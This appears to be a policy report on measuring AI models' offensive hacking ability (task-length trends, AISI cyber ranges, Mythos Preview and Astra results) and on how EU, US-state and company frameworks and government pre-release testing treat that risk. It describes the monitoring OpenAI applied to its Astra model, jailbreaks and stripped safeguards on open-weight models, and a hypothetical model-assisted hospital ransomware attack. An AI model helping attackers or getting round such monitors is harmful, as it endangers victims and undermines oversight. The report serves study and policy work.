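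This study is weak evidence that models don't help, because everyone used the model second, so its effect can't be separated from practice, tiredness and any difference between the two challenges. The models of 2024 were also far less capable than today's. In a later study of defensive work, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people got significantly better at spotting intrusions when they worked with a model, but that is little evidence of how much models help attackers.

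Uplift studies need many volunteers, and models may improve before the results are published. These studies may also matter less once a model can carry out an attack on its own. Someone who obtains such a model without its safeguards needs little skill, so evaluators can learn something about what novices could do with it by testing the model by itself.

### Task length and how fast it doubles

Once models solve nearly everything in a test, the score can't distinguish between them. Task length, also known as a time horizon, is an attempt to put models on a scale of hours instead. The evaluation nonprofit METR used it for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking. It works as follows:

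1. Rate each task by the time a skilled person needs to do it.
2. Run the model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A simple curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^k)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Task length is the time a human would take, and the model may take much more or less time.

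AISI mostly uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%, which gives a shorter task length for the same model (one hour instead of four in this example). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks are similar to those in AISI's test suite. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in the suite and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

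Researchers then track how long the task length takes to double. If it doubles every d months, then:

task length after m months = starting length × 2^(m / d)

Small differences in the estimated doubling time lead to large differences in projected task length after a year or two. A one-hour task length grows to eight hours in a year if it doubles every four months, but only to about 2.8 hours if it doubles every eight months.

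AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April from two British ministers (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), gave AISI's assessment as four months. It is unclear whether the ministers rounded down or had a newer estimate. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

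| Estimate | Success rate used | Doubling time | One-hour task length after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 hours |
| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | Not stated | 4 months | 8 hours |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 hours |

The ministers wrote that "capabilities" were doubling, but "task length" would be more accurate, since a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

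The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. But in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite was too easy to determine that model's task length.

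### The effect of the budget

For its 4.7-month estimate, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and with more of them it can plan more, try more things and correct more mistakes. The cap makes models easier to compare over time but lowers their scores.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many older models soon stopped making progress, so the size of their token budget hardly mattered. Newer models gain much more from a large budget. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models could complete tasks of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation.

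The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months, for example, to about three. This was AISI's newest estimate of the trend, and it suggests that even the four-month figure may understate the pace of progress for attackers with money to spend.

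Cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

A model's measured hacking ability also depends on its scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. AISI uses a simple scaffold. A determined attacker could build a better one, so the published figures probably understate what an expert could do with these models.

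### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Later that month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results from two kinds of test, including expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on these 73% of the time. AISI gave it up to 50 million tokens per puzzle and averaged the results of five runs.

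AISI also ran the model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It completed the whole attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

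In May, AISI reported results for a later version of the model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones three times. Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely, because a model that succeeds in three of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results do show that such attacks had become possible, and AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

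### Was Mythos a leap?

When Anthropic announced the model, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two skills separately.

For exploitation, it combined about fifteen sets of test results into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Part of the disagreement came from mixing up two versions of Mythos Preview, since an early version performed much like GPT-5.5. The models also scored close to the maximum on many of the tests in the first comparisons, which hid the difference.

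Models already scored close to the maximum on existing tests of finding vulnerabilities in source code, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits a leap in the models' ability, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own code. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort.

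The best evidence against a leap in hacking ability comes from curl, a data-transfer program whose code many people and several AI tools had already checked. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier tools. The security startup AISLE also claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw is probably easier than discovering it.

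By contrast, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models had been too. The clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which save staff a lot of checking. To settle the question, someone would have to run old and new models over the same code with the same budget.

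### The models of late 2026

AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the NCSC and the American security company SpecterOps. The range represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. To succeed, an agent had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

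On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The times and costs in this table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
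| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are much more informative than three in ten. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 70%. The models also worked differently from earlier ones, forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools.

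The most serious weakness in the test was a network setup mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what they can do once inside than of whether they could have got in. There was also no security team to notice the attack. AISI had, for technical reasons, turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and the computers lacked the latest updates.

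Irregular had been more cautious, finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Its finding may be compatible with AISI's, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and an error in AISI's setup made the network easier to attack.

Other features of the test probably made the score too low. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

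Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

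AISI ran the Astra models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Attackers may soon not need to bypass such safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

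## How laws and company frameworks define unacceptable cyber risk

Developers have to act on a test score only if a law or company policy requires it. The European Union requires developers to set their own limits and justify them to a regulator. California and New York define a catastrophe by its casualties and damage, and require developers to publish how they would prevent one. None of these laws sets a level of hacking ability above which a company may not release a model. Companies' own policies mostly define unacceptable risk by what a model can do.

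### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, which could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

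The article does not list the risks, so it does not specify whether helping a hacker counts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence means "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". It includes making attacks significantly easier for malicious people to carry out, or significantly more damaging.

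The definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It covers both a person using the model as a tool and an agent acting alone. The Code's glossary does not define "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly", so each company has to decide what those terms mean for its own models.

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose, always including the four named ones, and writes scenarios for each. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group using the model to attack water companies.
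2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside information such as incident records and expert opinion, tests the model, works out how each scenario could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a verbal rating such as "moderate".
3. **Set risk tiers.** The company defines levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For some other risks a company may use different criteria, but for cyber offence it must use tiers.
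4. **Judge acceptability.** It compares the results with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and attackers may get round the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate.** If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and out, limit access to vetted users, improve security against theft, or withhold the model altogether.
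6. **Repeat.** The company goes back to the first step and assesses the model again with the new safeguards in place.

A company must complete this process at least once before putting a model on the EU market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

Suppose a company sets its next tier at 50% success on a cyber range, and better scaffolds have typically added 15 points to its models' scores after release. To leave a sensible safety margin, the company would treat a score of 35% as reaching the tier.

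The main weakness is that the company writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the results. To limit this, the Code requires the company to send the EU AI Office a report before release, explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only flattering ones. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act.

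### Forecasting the next tier

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. This is presumably so that safeguards are ready before the model is, since some safeguards take months to build.

The task lengths described earlier give one way to make such a forecast. If a company defined its next tier by task length, then:

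months until the next tier = doubling time × log₂(tier length / current length)

Suppose a company's best model can do 10-hour tasks and the next tier starts at 40 hours, which is two doublings away. At AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, the company would reach that tier in 16 months. At the February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it would take a little over nine. A forecast would therefore need to give a wide range, and a wider one if the tier also depended on something harder to extrapolate, such as stealth.

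Outsiders may never see these forecasts, because companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their full framework but can publish a shorter version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary that the company wrote to meet both the EU Code and California law, has three cyber tiers but no dates.

### California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, uses a much narrower definition. It requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk", and a possible cyberattack falls under that term only if it meets all of these conditions:

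- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
- The model would carry out the cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The last condition excludes much of what governments worry about. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. But the act does not specify whose oversight counts. A developer's lawyer would probably argue that a criminal who approves each step is overseeing the model, and a regulator could reply that lawmakers meant responsible oversight. The act also does not define "cyberattack."

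For a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by contrast, the model only has to give a person expert-level assistance to meet the act's definition. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of malicious use, so its stated concern is wider than the definition it adopted.

The single-incident condition also excludes harm spread across many separate attacks, which AI makes more likely. If cheap copies of an agent carried out 2,000 separate ransomware attacks costing $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no attack would come near the threshold. Attacks through one shared supplier might count as a single incident, though the act contains no rule for counting them.

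SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk and the safeguards they apply. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers choose their own thresholds, so in principle a developer could satisfy the act with a cyber threshold that covers only fully autonomous attacks.

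New York has adopted the same definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The original version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, instead used the test of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

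The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the condition about human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two definitions are the same. However, New York generally gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office.

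| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations (presumed) | More than 10^26 operations |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Many small attacks | Can count together | Each incident counts separately |
| A person directs the attack | Covered | Probably not covered |
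| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer |

A clear figure is easier to argue about in court than the EU's wording, and it keeps companies from having to treat every phishing email as a potential catastrophe. But a developer cannot measure deaths before release, so it still has to work out which model abilities could lead to a disaster on that scale, and the figure does not help much with that.

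### NIST's draft guide and China's framework

NIST approached the problem through voluntary guidance. It published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. "Dual-use" means that the same model can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The draft advises developers to:

- predict how people might misuse a model before they build it;
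- decide in advance how much risk they will accept;
- protect the model from theft;
- measure the risk and put safeguards in place before release;
- watch for misuse afterwards.

The second draft added an appendix on cyber misuse.

AI 800-1 sets no cyber threshold. Its main contribution is to emphasize marginal risk, the additional harm that a model's uplift makes possible. SB 53 applies a narrower version of the same idea by excluding risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

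Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but it can hide a gradual increase in total risk. If each new model is only slightly better at hacking than those already available, no single release adds much risk, but the total keeps growing.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version warned that AI could automate attacks, find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code, and that this would make attacks easier to launch and harder to stop. The second version added a way to grade risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. Neither version sets a level of deaths or damage at which a cyber risk becomes unacceptable. The framework is advisory, but China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the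 state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

### The companies' thresholds

The laws leave developers to choose their own thresholds, so the companies' policies largely determine when a safeguard becomes necessary. The best comparison is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes four kinds of threshold:

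- A compute threshold counts the operations used in training. It is easy to measure, but a model that took more computation is not always more dangerous.
- A capability threshold describes what the model can do.
- An outcome threshold describes a harmful event and asks how far the model would help bring it about. Realistic scenarios are hard to write.
- A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. It measures the danger most directly, but nobody can estimate the numbers reliably.

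Most companies use capability thresholds for cyber risk as a compromise between what matters and what they can measure. The table's wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind is as of January 2026.

| Threshold | What the model would have to be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards before release |
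| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Investigation and possible limits on access |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Reviewed safety case before general release, and stronger protection of model weights |

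The consequences listed for OpenAI come from its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The last two entries in the right-hand column reflect Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 policies. Anthropic's policy committed the company to investigate the capability with experts and to consider tiered access or a phased release, but it did not tie the cyber threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, as described earlier. Google DeepMind's policy required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

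The other members' thresholds vary even more. Amazon's is a model that a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, could use to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta's first threshold is automated compromise of a whole company network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication switched on. Microsoft has four levels, from low to critical.

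The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies agree on two central dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an entire attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats a model's discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as an important warning sign.

### A model reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, had performed well enough in internal tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

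Before it was certain of the risk, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, tightened the isolation of its test environments, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

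The new monitoring used small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checked.

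On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reported that OpenAI had concluded its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" rating therefore means that a model needs more safeguards, but the company may still release it.

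The case is fairly good evidence that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does. Pausing training is expensive, and OpenAI acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof. But OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened only weeks earlier, as a reason for slowing down. It also judged its own safeguards, and it released the model 27 days after first reporting the danger. It has since said it will revise the Preparedness Framework. The revision could make the policy stricter, but a company can also loosen a voluntary threshold that has become inconvenient.

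In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes. The company now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Why cyber thresholds are hard to set

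The greatest difficulty is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, so safeguards triggered by a threshold may hinder both. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Companies can try to separate defenders from attackers by giving vetted defenders more access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that credentials can be forged, people change jobs, trusted organisations employ some untrustworthy people, and small organisations may not have the staff to complete a demanding application. Automated filters also have limits, because the same request for exploit code may come from a penetration tester or a thief, and an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

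Thresholds also go out of date. Software makers fix old vulnerabilities and introduce new ones, and an ability that looks exceptional now may later become part of routine security checks. A threshold that compares a model with "publicly available" tools changes as those tools change, so the same score could exceed it one year and not the next.

Companies add to the uncertainty by writing of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum admits that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift these terms mean. There is also little agreement on what counts as best-practice security, which may explain why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical although Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

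Most thresholds concern unskilled attackers. States and other expert groups may gain less from a model, but they could do much more damage with it. It is unclear whether a company should worry more about one attacker who can now cause a disaster or thousands of beginners who can each do a little harm. California's law addresses only the first because it measures harm per incident.

No single test can show that a model poses an unacceptable cyber risk. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and testing models on the steps that usually hold attackers back, such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, or gaining wider access inside a network. It also suggests using training computation to decide which models need attention, then comparing each one with an existing reference model. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough.

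### An invented attack on a hospital

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe, California and New York after New York's law takes effect. The company's tests show that the model could help a moderately skilled person do the following.

The person, a former IT technician, picks a regional hospital whose remote-access server has a known vulnerability that staff have not patched. The model explains the flaw, writes an exploit and suggests where administrators' passwords might be stored. The person runs the commands, chooses which systems to access next, and encrypts the patient records. The hospital cancels operations for nine days. Three patients die, a dozen more suffer serious harm, and the attack costs $40 million.

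Under the EU Code, the company clearly has to assess this risk because the model has made it easier to attack a hospital, which is a critical system. An attack on one hospital may not be "large-scale", but the same help would work against many others. The company could still release the model if it can justify, with a safety margin, that refusals, monitoring and other safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

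The Californian and New York definitions probably exclude the attack, both because the harm is too small and because a person is in charge.

| Version of the attack | Catastrophic risk in California and New York? |
|---|---|
| A person directs it; three people die | Probably not |
| A person directs it through a supplier shared by 60 hospitals; 200 people die | Probably not |
| An agent does it alone; three people die | No |
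| An agent does it alone through the shared supplier; 200 people die | Yes, if the developer could have foreseen it |

In the second row, the most troubling case, two hundred deaths would probably still fall outside the cyberattack clause because a person was directing the model. The same number of deaths would have counted if that person had used the model's expert help to release a chemical weapon. A developer also has to consider the worst foreseeable attack, not just the one in its first test, so it would have a duty to manage the risk if evidence showed that the model could act alone against a shared supplier.

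The companies' thresholds give different answers again, because they depend on the model's abilities more than on the victim.

| Company definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not on these facts | The person still runs the attack, and the vulnerability is already known |
| Amazon | Not on these facts | The attacker's skill fits, but the model has found no new vulnerability |
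| Microsoft, High | Probably reached | The model gives a person with low to medium skill meaningful help with a disruptive attack on critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Unclear | The attack is destructive, but may not be "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Unclear | It depends on how many such attacks the model would add |

Even one company's documents can imply different risk levels for similar attacks. OpenAI's public framework puts help with known methods of attack in its lowest tier, which seems to fit the hospital case. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says "High" includes models that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions aimed at real-world effects. On that reading, a model that helped with a more elaborate version of the hospital attack could reach High even if a person directed the attack throughout.

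Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to covering repeated attacks. If the model led to 40 additional hospital attacks like this one in a year, the expected harm would be 120 deaths and $1.6 billion in costs. No single attack would come near the Californian threshold, but together they could well amount to harm "at severe scale", a phrase that Google DeepMind's threshold does not quantify.

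## Government testing of models before release

OpenAI itself decided that Astra was dangerous, and then that its own safeguards were good enough. Governments would like to check such judgements by testing a model before the public can use it. The EU AI Office has a legal right to evaluate models, but British and American testers depend mainly on the developer's consent.

### How a government tests a model it does not own

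The agency and the developer first agree on what the agency may test, when, and how it will protect the developer's secrets. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the agency's testers send it tasks, much as a customer would, so it doesn't have to hand over the model weights.

Test results depend on which version of a model is tested. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses many requests about hacking, so a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. AISI tested the Astra models without these safeguards, which better shows what the models could do for an attacker who bypassed the safeguards. Testers also need the customer version if they want to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

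The testers run the kinds of test described earlier and report their findings to the developer, which can then add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or delay the launch. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

A developer that shares an early version of a model has time to fix what the testers find, but further training may make the results out of date. The results for a nearly finished version stay valid, but the company may already have planned its launch. A month is enough to run automated tests, but not to build a new one if the existing ones are too easy for a model. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range.

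### The British and American test centres

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American centre test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Other leading developers made similar agreements in May 2026, reportedly including Google, Microsoft and xAI.

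CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April, a new director left within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has run the center since then.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring more money and influence.

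Publication matters partly because testers make mistakes. AISI disclosed the network error in its hardest range, so readers could take it into account. If an agency made a similar error in an unpublished test, it might misjudge a model without any outsider noticing.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

*New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), reports that the administration withdrew an earlier draft of this order after technology executives had gathered for the signing. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The order that Trump signed a few weeks later, on 2 June 2026, cut this to 30. Ninety days can be longer than a product cycle, so the shorter period makes it much easier for a developer to take part.

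The text on the White House website sets out the following scheme:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the development of a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to do this and may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still under development.
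3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The arrangement must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
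5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March and the partners access on 31 March, the public might have to wait until May or later, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public.

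The order also does not specify what happens if the tests reveal a serious danger. Section 3 gives the government no power to stop a release, so officials would have to persuade the developer or use another law. The clause against licensing does not restrict those other laws, because it applies only to section 3. The order gives no right to sue to developers that dispute their model's designation or to companies that fail to become trusted partners.

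### The export-control directive against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used one of those other laws. It directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer.

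The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the directive and gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit that is suing the administration. Anthropic presumably could not work out in that time which of its customers were foreign nationals. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to an undisclosed group of trusted partners.

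Anthropic said the government's security concern did not justify the directive. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the administration to withdraw it. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that removing them would deprive defenders of a valuable tool.

The case is a poor example of testing before release because Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Transformer criticised the government for acting without formal tests or an agreed threshold.

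On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited launch and knew who the partners were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

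### The framework that nobody may read

Section 3 left the details of the scheme to a voluntary framework due at the start of August. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

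Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, which rely on unnamed people familiar with White House meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

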